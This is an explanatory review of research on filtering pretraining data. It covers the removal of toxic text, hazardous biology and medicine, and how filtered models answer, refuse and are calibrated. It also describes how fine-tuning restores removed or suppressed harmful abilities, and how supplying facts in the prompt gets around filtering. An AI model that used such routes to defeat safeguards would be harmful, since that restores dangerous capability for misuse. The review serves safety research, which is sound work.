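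*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) examines how model size affects the value of filtering. The researchers trained models of different sizes on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, either unfiltered or after one of five standard filters for language and quality. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did best when trained on filtered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more, given enough training, predicted text better when trained on the unfiltered sample. The researchers suggest that a large enough model can handle bad text in parts of the network that don't interfere with the rest.

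None of the five filters targeted toxicity, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not how they behaved. The result still weakens the case that developers must remove toxic text to protect a model's general abilities. But if larger models do keep different kinds of text apart, the crowding that Li and colleagues blame for poor steering should matter less, and adding more toxic text should help less.

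A model can recognise harmful text without being able to produce it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that deleting selected parameters from a trained model sharply reduced harmful responses but left its ability to detect and explain harm largely intact. Later fine-tuning on harmful examples restored most of the harmful behaviour. A toxicity filter can't separate recognising harm from producing it, because it removes the examples a model would use to learn both. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) suggests that models represent technical facts differently from toxicity, so the trade-off may also be different for technical facts.

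## Training experiments without hazardous knowledge

Filtering seems to work better on hazardous facts than on toxicity. Two groups showed in 2025 that removing text about weapons or dangerous biology before pretraining reduces a model's knowledge of those subjects, with little loss of other abilities. But a filtered model can still use the missing facts when someone supplies them. And when the developer of a much larger model removed data on computer security in 2026, the model kept most of its hacking ability.

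### Removing 35 million documents

The most detailed public experiment is *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI (a nonprofit laboratory), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion included more scientific papers and example instructions. For the models trained on filtered data, they used some of the remaining text twice so that every model trained for the same length of time.

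The researchers tried to remove facts, rather than recipes for weapons, that appear in published virology and microbiology papers. These facts are harmless in themselves, but someone would need to know them before doing anything dangerous. Because of this choice, the researchers could publish their results in full.

To make the blocklist, the researchers used the language model Llama 3.3 to extract technical terms from 15,231 such papers, then kept the 6,178 terms most specific to the subject. A document failed if it contained two or more of them. During the main phase of training, both the strong and the weak filter deleted every document that failed, which was 8.42% of the total, or about 35 million documents. The two filters differed only in the final phase, when the weak one used a classifier to restore documents. Even the version that used the classifier throughout added less than 1%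 to the computation needed for training.

Most of the deleted documents were probably harmless. The researchers had Llama label about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged, and it found the targeted knowledge in about 8,500 of them, or 11%. The blocklist includes ordinary medical terms such as "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly". The researchers had chosen to risk removing harmless documents so that they would miss fewer hazardous ones.

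### What the filtered models no longer knew

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Random guessing should score 25%, but it is easy to score higher by exploiting patterns in the options. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three existing models scored 50–55% when they saw the options without the questions.

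The researchers therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without being shown the questions. They also made a fill-in version, which never shows the model the options together. Software calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusts it for the answer's length and takes the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. Random guessing would score 25% on both versions.

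| Test (% correct) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat-related facts, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biothreat-related facts, fill-in | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

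Filtering lowered the models' scores on the fill-in questions to about chance. Their multiple-choice scores stayed 9 or 10 points above chance, probably because a model that sees four options side by side can rule some out without knowing the answer. When the researchers gave an unfiltered and a filtered model extra practice on multiple-choice questions, both gained about two points and the gap remained, so unfamiliarity with exams doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores.

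Scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed, except for a seven-point rise on LAMBADA, which filtering out biology doesn't obviously explain. The paper gives the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score as 47.1% in one place and 51.9% in another, so differences of a point or two in the table mean little.

The unfiltered model had learned little. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 46.3% on the fill-in questions. More training also gives a model more opportunities to learn a fact from a document the filter missed, so a stronger model trained with the same filter might score further above chance.

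### What happens to harmless biology

The researchers were surprised that removing nearly a tenth of the documents did so little harm. In their summary of *Deep Ignorance*, they concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

Their tests don't fully support that conclusion. To test knowledge of harmless biology, they used MMLU's high-school and college questions and left out virology and medical genomics, which overlap too much with the targeted knowledge. That choice makes sense for showing that the filter is selective, but virology is probably where filtering removes the most harmless knowledge. A filtered model could pass a college biology exam and still be of little use to someone developing a vaccine. The weak filter should cause less of this loss, because in the final phase they put back biology papers that the classifier had approved.

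### Further training on the removed subject

Safeguards that developers add to open-weight models after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training. The effect of filtering in *Deep Ignorance* lasted much longer. After the filtered models were trained for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, their scores had risen but were still below those of the unfiltered model. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't raise their scores.

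The researchers point out that 300 million tokens is not a large amount, only about 0.05% of what the models were trained on in pretraining. They expect a shortage of good text on dangerous subjects to be a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing, but they didn't test this. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) cautions, on theoretical grounds, that the absence of information from a model does not by itself guarantee that the model will resist tampering.

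These results seem to conflict with the 4chan experiment, in which more toxic text made toxicity easier to control. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the results differ because of what the filter removes. A precise fact appears in only a few documents, and a model that has never seen it can't easily guess it. Rudeness and willingness to go along with a harmful request are propensities, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere in its training data.

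To test this, the researchers took two 1.7-billion-parameter models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, one of which was trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to further training on harmful answers, and examples in the prompt more easily led it to behave badly. This fits their explanation. But the models were also much smaller and the filter was of a different kind, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between facts and propensities.

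### Why a fall of 2.9 points counts as 33%

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested their filter for weapons-related text by training pairs of models on the same number of documents, one model on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text. Accuracy on WMDP questions about weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8% with filtering, which they report as a 33% reduction.

This figure is based only on how far each model scored above chance. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 percentage points above chance and the filtered one 5.8, a loss of one third. Measured against the whole score, the fall is less than 9%.

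Subtracting chance is reasonable. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest. Its accuracy will be

k + (1 − k)/4

An accuracy of 33.7% then corresponds to knowing 11.6% of the answers, and 30.8% to knowing 7.7%. Knowledge falls by a third, but that is only about 4 questions in 100. Each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points. If those margins are standard errors, the reduction could easily be from 28% to 39%.

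By the same measure, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42–50% of the above-chance score on multiple-choice questions and 84–100% on fill-in questions. The two experiments used different questions, models and filters, so this doesn't show which filter was better. Chen and colleagues' filter did not significantly lower scores on tests of prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and harmless chemistry and biology. They tried several thresholds and reported the 33% for one that gave a good balance, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

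Chen and colleagues also tried to improve the filter. They had no labelled documents, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write harmful and harmless ones and tested six kinds of classifier on them. Claude itself, following written instructions, did best but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. They instead used a small fine-tuned model that did almost as well, then had Claude check what it flagged. Models trained on the output of this two-step filter scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. A classifier's score on a test set is therefore a poor guide to what a model will know after training.

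### Supplying the missing facts

A model doesn't need to learn a fact in training if it can read the fact in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 new questions, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. In the "closed-book" version, the model saw only the question. In the "open-book" version, it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer.

The filtered models scored near chance when they had to answer from memory, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when they were given a relevant passage. They lacked the facts but could still understand text about them. A company that runs its model on its own servers could therefore give vetted biologists a version connected to a database of sensitive papers, and everyone else a version without the database.

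This is a serious weakness in an open-weight model because the developer can't control what users put in the prompt or whether they connect the model to a search engine. The researchers argued in 2025 that a model with a search tool would add little, since a person could use the same tool directly. That argument has weakened as models have become better at finding, combining and acting on sources by themselves. The open-book test was also easy because it always supplied the right passage. A model that had to find the passage itself would need suitable search terms, and nobody has shown how much filtering hampers its ability to choose them.

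### Why false documents didn't help

Teaching a model false facts might keep it ignorant for longer than only leaving out true ones. An earlier Anthropic experiment had changed a model's beliefs by training it on artificial documents, and *Deep Ignorance* tried the same on a larger scale. The researchers had Claude rewrite their collection of biology papers in two ways. The subtle version changed technical details in ways that a non-expert wouldn't notice, such as describing the anthrax bacterium as growing in square orange colonies. The cruder version replaced the dangerous subject matter with school-level facts about cells. The researchers then mixed these documents into the final phase of pretraining.

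The false documents slightly slowed the models' relearning of the subject, as measured by multiple-choice questions. Otherwise they did not improve on filtering alone, and they often raised the scores they were supposed to lower.

The researchers offer two explanations but tested neither. One is that the rewritten papers were false but still full of biological vocabulary. A model that has learned which terms belong together can often rule out an option whose terms don't fit. Ruling out one option in four raises the expected score from 25% to 33%. On fill-in questions, the model may assign the right answer a higher probability because of its wording. If so, the models improved on the test without learning anything dangerous.

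The other explanation is that the invented claims may have contradicted each other. Claude rewrote each paper separately, so it might have given a protein one function in one paper and a different one in the next. Contradictory claims wouldn't teach a model any one false belief that could get in the way of the true one. A developer who wanted to try again would first need to invent a coherent false biology, then write all the documents to match it.

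### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used the documents that filtering would discard as examples of what not to learn. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages, after removing the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens.

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, so as to lower its prediction loss *L* on the text:

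θ ← θ − η∇L(ordinary text)

Here ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. After every 50 such steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step the other way, using the most medical of the removed documents:

θ ← θ + cη∇L(medical text)

This makes the model worse at predicting medical text. The number *c*, usually 5, sets how strong the suppression is. (Their actual update rule is more elaborate but follows the same idea.)

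They then trained the finished models on medical papers and counted how many tokens each needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
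| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The advantage of suppression grew quickly with model size, even though the largest model used a weaker setting (*c* = 3). Filtering alone did not show this growth. In the largest model, token filtering, the method in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), lasted about twice as long as document filtering.

Suppression somewhat reduced performance on biology, the nearest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep, but at the largest model size it did only slightly more damage than filtering alone. It barely affected predictions of general text.

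All of these amounts are tiny compared with pretraining. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of what the largest model was pretrained on, and every model caught up in the end. The 0.1 million tokens for filtering alone is also far less than the 300 million that the models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood. Much of the gap probably comes from differences between the tests. A model gets better at predicting medical papers as soon as it learns their style and vocabulary, whereas answering exam questions requires particular facts. Medicine is also a much broader subject than the one *Deep Ignorance* removed, and plenty of it presumably remained in the other 80% of the text.

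One of Glarou and Jaggi's side experiments shows that a very low score just after training can mean a model's knowledge is disrupted rather than missing. The software that updates a model keeps a running record of recent steps. When ordinary training and suppression shared one record, the smallest model seemed to forget far more medicine than when each had its own, and the damage to biology was over 40 times as large. Nearly all of the extra loss in medicine disappeared within the first few steps of further training.

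Nobody has yet tried the method on hazardous knowledge or on models of a practical size. The method also requires the developer to keep the dangerous text and train on it, so it would not help with text that the developer is not legally allowed to use.

### Results from larger models

Developers of specialised biology models have also begun leaving out dual-use data, as *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) notes. Few controlled comparisons exist for language models above 7 billion parameters.

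Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes experiments on smaller models, at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Researchers from Anthropic and AE Studio gave the models a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject, such as virology, and let only that group learn from text on the subject. Deleting the group afterwards worked about as well as filtering out the text at all seven sizes. The difference between a model with the group and one without it grew with size, so removing a subject seems to matter more in larger models. However, the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, not what they could do.

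The largest comparison so far involves Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot removed data related to computer security from the training data but kept general programming. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without such measures. The filtered model failed twice as often, but it still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot has since released the model's weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

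This intervention was weaker than the ones in 2025. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot removed the data from mid-training, a late phase that uses selected text, and from reinforcement learning. The model was built on Kimi K3, which would already have learned from any security text in its main pretraining corpus. Filtering from the beginning might have had a larger effect.

It might also have had much the same effect, because hacking seems to depend more on general skill than on particular facts. Maier reports that Moonshot traced the model's growing hacking ability to security-related text in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, but that the model kept most of that ability after the company removed both. A good programmer can notice that a program fails to check its input without having read about hacking, whereas someone who has never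 read about a particular virus can't work out its properties by reasoning alone. Anthropic's researchers say some dangerous abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly, which they call an open problem for both filtering and their own method.

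## What filtered models do with questions about the missing subject

When users ask a filtered model about the missing subject, it might decline to answer, answer with low confidence, or make something up. Small models trained without medical text often gave wrong or meaningless answers to health questions, though some learned to refuse such questions more readily than an unfiltered model did. Nobody appears to have measured whether a filtered model is less confident about the missing subject.

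### Removing medicine word by word

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and tried to remove medicine while keeping nearby subjects such as biology.

One study compared document filtering with two kinds of token filtering. In loss masking, the model reads medical words but isn't trained to predict them. Token removal also replaces each medical word with a placeholder, so the model doesn't read the word either. A document filter would probably leave a farming article that mentions salmonella once unchanged, while token removal would hide only that word.

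Such passing mentions are common. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. The document filter flagged 18% of documents, and about half of the tokens in those were not medical. To find the medical words, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features, many of them matching a recognisable topic. They used 600 medical features to label a sample of text, then trained a small classifier on those labels and used it to label the whole corpus.

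The loss of medical ability can be measured as a compute slowdown, which is how many times more computation a filtered model needs than an unfiltered one to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 times with document filtering and over 7,000 times with token removal. Both figures grew with model size.

If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, computation grows roughly with the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore puts the 1.8-billion-parameter model level with an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters, and a 7,000-fold slowdown with one of about 22 million. No model in the series is that small, so the 7,000-fold figure probably depends on extending the trend line beyond the available data.

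On two medical exams, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored about as well as guessing. On other subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model, except that token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. In smaller models, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. This is another reason to expect little from filtering only a late phase of training, as Moonshot did.

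Rathi and Radford also found that, for the same drop in medical ability, token filtering harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did. Glarou and Jaggi's results don't clearly confirm this. In their largest model, token filtering raised the prediction loss by 3.04 on correct medical answers and 1.01 on biology answers, compared with 1.27 and 0.44 for document filtering. With either filter, the loss rose about three times as much on medicine as on biology. Glarou and Jaggi did not adjust the filters to remove equal amounts of medical ability, so this isn't a direct test.

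### How much a leaky filter gives back

A chess experiment suggests why passing mentions matter so much. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on records of games but withheld training on some or all of the replies to check. They found that the odds of a legal reply followed a simple rule:

odds(*f*) = *f* × odds(1) + (1 − *f*) × odds(0)

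Here *f* is the share of examples that remain, odds(1) are the odds for a model trained on all of them, and odds(0) are the odds for a model trained on none. The rule compares models that predict the rest of the text equally well.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly if it trains on all the examples about a subject, and a 20% chance if it trains on none. These are odds of 9 and 0.25. If a filter misses 10% of the examples, weighting the odds by the shares missed and removed gives 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 1.125, or a 53% chance. Removing 90% of the examples therefore lowers the chance of a correct answer by 37 percentage points, only about half of the 70-point drop from removing them all.

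The rule worked without adjustment for replies to check and for the capitals of countries in a 7-billion-parameter model, but other skills needed extra fitted parameters. If medicine behaves similarly, the medical sentences a document filter leaves behind could explain much of the difference between 30 and 7,000.

Marosi and Antal also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models improved, as it did with medicine. Better models also needed less training to regain the withheld skill. The best chess models needed less than 1% of the training tokens that an untrained model did, not counting a short warm-up. Marosi and Antal therefore describe filtering as a delay.

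### Fluent answers without the knowledge

Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to chat, asked them common health questions, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each answer was fluent, relevant and correct. The paper's main text reports that token filtering made answers ten times less likely to be correct, while a figure caption gives a factor of up to 20. The tenfold figure is safer to use, but the test was lenient because an answer could count as correct without answering the question.

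The paper includes sample answers from each model, summarised here for two questions.

| Training | How do adults usually get botulism? | How can you tell a cold from Covid? |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | From contaminated food | By the symptoms and how long they last |
| Document filtering | From food poisoning, including toxins made by fungi | A cold occurs below 40°F and Covid below 70°F |
| Loss masking | From bullying, peer pressure and social media | Covid is associated with temperatures below 0°C |
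| Token removal | From cell division | Both involve a lack of heat |

All three filtered models answered as if "cold" meant a low temperature, its usual meaning outside medicine. The paper gives 15 sample answers from filtered models, and none includes a statement that the model doesn't know.

The document-filtered model may be the most misleading of the three because it kept enough medical vocabulary to sound informed. When asked whether doctors can correct diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, it described a rare genetic disorder of the pancreas that affects one person in 1,000. That is harder to dismiss than an answer about cell division causing botulism. Five questions are too few to establish a pattern, and much larger models might produce more convincing errors or learn to avoid them.

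The chess models also fell back on what was normal in the rest of their training. One model trained without replies to check gave 48% of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king were not in check. A fully trained model gave such moves 2%. Yet the first model was still good at choosing among legal replies. When there were at least two, the one it gave the highest probability matched the player's move 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the fully trained model.

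A chess program can reject an illegal move automatically. Most false medical statements can't be caught this way, so a user who doesn't already know the answer may not notice the error.

### Training a filtered model to refuse

Removing a subject from the training data might make a model harder to control if the model can't recognise questions about that subject. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then asking new questions of both kinds. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

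The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

That last result depends partly on how the model has to refuse. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary questions and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model on medical ones. Token removal still gave the best result.

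They also trained probes on the models' activations to see what the models could distinguish. The filtered models were only slightly worse than the unfiltered ones at separating medical from non-medical words, and the difference shrank as the models grew. Telling neurology from infectious disease was harder. The token-filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model, while the document-filtered one did about as well.

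A developer might therefore be able to make a token-filtered model refuse all virology questions, but not get it to refuse questions about making a virus more contagious while still answering questions about flu vaccines. Rathi and Radford tested this finer distinction only on models with 61 million parameters, so larger models may do better.

### Calibration on a missing subject

Refusal training teaches a model to decline questions on subjects the developer chose in advance. A well-calibrated model would be more useful, because its confidence would fall wherever its knowledge was poor, including on subjects the developer had not thought to check.

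Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of answers in group *k* and *n* is the total. Take an invented model that answers 100 questions:

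| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| 50% | 40 | 18 | 45% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0, even if it knew nothing. For example, on four-option questions it could give each option a probability of 25% and be right a quarter of the time.

An overall expected calibration error (ECE) can hide poor calibration on one subject. Suppose a model is 90% confident in each of 1,000 answers, and is right on 90% of the 950 ordinary questions but only 30% of the 50 medical ones. Its overall accuracy is 87%, so its ECE is only 3 points, even though its confidence on the medical questions is 60 points too high. Researchers therefore have to measure calibration separately on the excluded subject to see how the exclusion affected it.

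No published study appears to have measured calibration in a model with a subject deliberately filtered out. *Deep Ignorance* and Rathi and Radford's experiments measured accuracy, prediction loss and behaviour, but not calibration.

### What theory predicts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect base models to be well calibrated on text like their training data. If a model consistently gives too much probability to the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its prediction loss, so training should push them down. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

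The argument doesn't apply to a subject that a filter has removed. Training on the remaining text never compares the model's predictions about medicine with real medical text, so it can't directly correct them. Kalai and colleagues identify questions unlike the training data as a separate source of error.

Even a well-calibrated base model would make things up. If a person's birthday was missing from its training data, the model might give every date a probability of about 1 in 365. Unless it has learned to answer "I don't know", it will still give a date, and that date will almost certainly be wrong.

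*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) has an earlier theorem that makes this more precise for arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from other facts. A calibrated model should make false statements about such facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A leaky filter could reduce a fact's mentions from dozens to one, so it would probably increase this kind of error.

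*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes how perfect calibration on rare facts can force a model to give some probability to statements that may be false.

Post-training could teach a filtered model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points. A filtered model guessing at random among four options would then score an average of 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 9 = −6.5 points per question, compared with zero for declining to answer.

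### Evidence from other gaps in knowledge

A filtered model asked about its missing subject is roughly comparable to any language model asked about events after its training data ends. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text from 1700 to 1913 and measured how well it predicted short descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Its predictions began to get worse around the cutoff and stayed worse for later events, while a modern model's did not. The model's probabilities therefore contain some sign that a subject is unfamiliar.

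But that sign does not reliably indicate knowledge. Luo and colleagues asked one version of the model, fine-tuned to follow instructions, about events before the cutoff, and it correctly explained and dated only 6.2% of them. Wording can also distort such measurements. In *Chronologic* (2026), models trained mainly on modern text sometimes did worse than guessing on questions about the past, because the correct answers were in an older style. A filtered model might likewise give a correct medical answer a low probability merely because the answer contains unfamiliar words.

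Post-training also affects how a chat model responds to questions about subjects missing from its training data. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares a version of Mistral Small with another model built on it. The Mistral model refused to answer nearly every question about events in 2025, which happened after its training data ended. The model built on it mostly gave wrong answers. The further training had evidently changed how the model responded to such questions without supplying the missing knowledge.

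Other results suggest that filtered chat models would be overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU. The tuned versions were more accurate but worse calibrated. In *MSQA* (2026), which tests knowledge of different cultures, most models were right only 20–50% of the time when they reported confidence above 90%. The best calibrated, GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, still had an expected calibration error of 34.1 points. The comparison with filtering is loose, because nobody had deliberately removed these subjects and the models may have seen some relevant text.

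A direct test would be fairly easy. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) separately measures whether a model can answer a question and whether it claims to know the answer, then looks for the date at which each declines. Researchers could take the same two measurements for a filtered subject. EleutherAI has already released matching filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*, though they would need chat training before researchers could test what they claim to know.

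### Two explanations for the difference between toxicity and medicine

Models trained on less toxic text become worse at recognising toxicity, but models trained with medical words removed learned to refuse medical questions more readily. *Deep Ignorance* gives a different explanation from Rathi and Radford for why filtering works better on technical subjects.

*Deep Ignorance* distinguishes precise facts from general propensities, which mainly explains why filtering keeps a model from learning a technical ability but not from picking up a habit such as rudeness.

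Rathi and Radford emphasise whether the model has seen the words before. A model trained without medical words can learn to refuse whenever a question contains words it has rarely seen. A model trained without abuse can't use the same shortcut, because it has seen most of the words abusive people use in other contexts. This mainly explains why the model can still recognise the subject.

The refusal results give the second explanation some support. Token removal was the only method that hid medical words from the model completely, and the only one that improved refusal. But the unfiltered model, which had seen all the medical words, also learned to refuse health questions without refusing many ordinary ones, so a model can use cues other than unfamiliarity. A model with partial knowledge might do worse than one with full knowledge or none, as the document-filtered model did in the main test.

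Both explanations could be true. Existing experiments can't separate them because medicine consists largely of precise facts in distinctive vocabulary, while everyday abuse is a propensity expressed in common words. To separate them, researchers would need to filter out text with a different combination, such as precise facts in common words or a propensity expressed in distinctive vocabulary. The table gives two possible cases and what each explanation would predict.

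| Text removed | If facts and propensities matter: does the ability stay away? | If unseen words matter: is refusal easy to teach? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Yes | Yes |
| Everyday abuse | No | No |
| Train timetables | Yes | No |
| Abuse in one forum's private slang | No | Yes |

Timetables contain precise facts but use ordinary words and numbers. If a model trained without them learned to refuse timetable questions as readily as the token-filtered models refused medical ones, unseen words could not be the main reason for the refusals. Filtering out private slang would test the other explanation, because the distinction between facts and propensities would look much weaker if the resulting model stayed polite even after some fine-tuning on abuse.

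A simpler test would need no new pretraining. Rathi and Radford checked for unwanted refusals with ordinary questions, most of which presumably used familiar words. Someone could ask the same models about a harmless subject whose vocabulary they had rarely seen, such as the parts of a sailing ship. If the models refused those questions too, they would have learned to refuse unfamiliar words, and a developer relying on them to refuse dangerous questions would also block many harmless ones.

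## Training experiments on values and moral judgement

Leaving text out of training can change a model's opinions and choices as well as its knowledge. Researchers have studied this by training models on politically slanted text, removing text about AI, and training only on old books and newspapers. They have rarely given these models moral dilemmas, and have barely studied how the models act when they have a real task to do.

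Knowing a moral norm, judging by it and acting on it are different things, and a model could do any one without the other two. For example, a model may know that many Americans in 1936 disapproved of married women taking paid jobs. If it also calls such work wrong, it judges by that norm. If it ranks married women lower when sorting job applications, it acts on the norm.

### Partisan news and forums

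Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text: left-wing, centrist and right-wing news, and Reddit posts sorted in much the same way. They first removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful, so overt abuse is unlikely to explain the results.

The researchers measured each model's politics with the political compass test, which uses agreement or disagreement with 62 statements to give a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. Training on left-wing or right-wing text generally moved the models in that direction. The largest shift they highlight was RoBERTa's after training on left-wing Reddit posts, from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, where lower is more liberal. Most shifts were much smaller, and training for longer on more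 partisan text did not push the models to the extremes.

The researchers then fine-tuned the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples for each. The table shows how well each version detected hate speech against each group.

| Extra pretraining text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | White people | Christians | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
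| Left-wing Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 87.7 | 86.2 |
| Right-wing news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 89.6 | 86.9 |
| Right-wing Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 87.7 | 83.7 |

Both left-wing versions were better than both right-wing ones at detecting abuse of Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues also conclude that right-wing versions were better at detecting abuse of white people and men. For men, this is true only of the right-wing version trained on news, because the one trained on Reddit posts had the lowest score of all. Most of the differences are a point or two, and overall scores varied by up to 0.8 points between repeated runs, so some of the pattern could be chance.

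Misinformation detection also varied with the political leaning of the training text. Left-wing versions were stricter with right-wing outlets and more lenient with outlets such as CNN and the *New York Times*, while right-wing versions did the opposite. For example, both right-wing versions failed to flag a false claim by Donald Trump about record crime, and both left-wing versions failed to flag an inaccurate statement by Bernie Sanders about water prices. Overall accuracy was 88.8% for the original RoBERTa, 88.6% after training on left-wing news and 86.0% after training on right-wing Reddit posts.

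A model's political slant can therefore affect what it recognises as harmful, even if every version receives the same training in recognising harm. This matters for opt-outs because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that politically neutral outlets block OpenAI's crawler far more often than partisan ones. But Feng and colleagues added large amounts of one-sided text to small models that had already finished pretraining. Removing some neutral outlets from a web corpus is a much milder change and probably has a smaller effect.

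### Do values come from pretraining or post-training?

If post-training determines a model's values, what a developer leaves out of pretraining may not matter much. More recent studies give evidence on both sides.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined samples of the training data from three open model families. About 5–6% of the pretraining documents were clearly left- or right-wing, with 1.7 to 2.6 left-wing documents for every right-wing one. The post-training data of one family, OLMo 3, contained fewer political documents but leaned further left, with ratios of 4.5 to 1 in one dataset and 6.3 to 1 in another.

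The researchers also gave each dataset a score on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare:

(S − O) / (S + O)

Here *S* is the number of documents that support a policy and *O* the number that oppose it. If 60 documents support it and 20 oppose it, the score is 0.5. The researchers compared these scores with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting guides and found a correlation of 0.88. Most of the models already showed this match before post-training.

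That suggests opinions come largely from pretraining. However, the pretraining datasets contained very similar positions on the eight issues, so the study can't show whether training on a corpus with different political views would have produced a model with different opinions.

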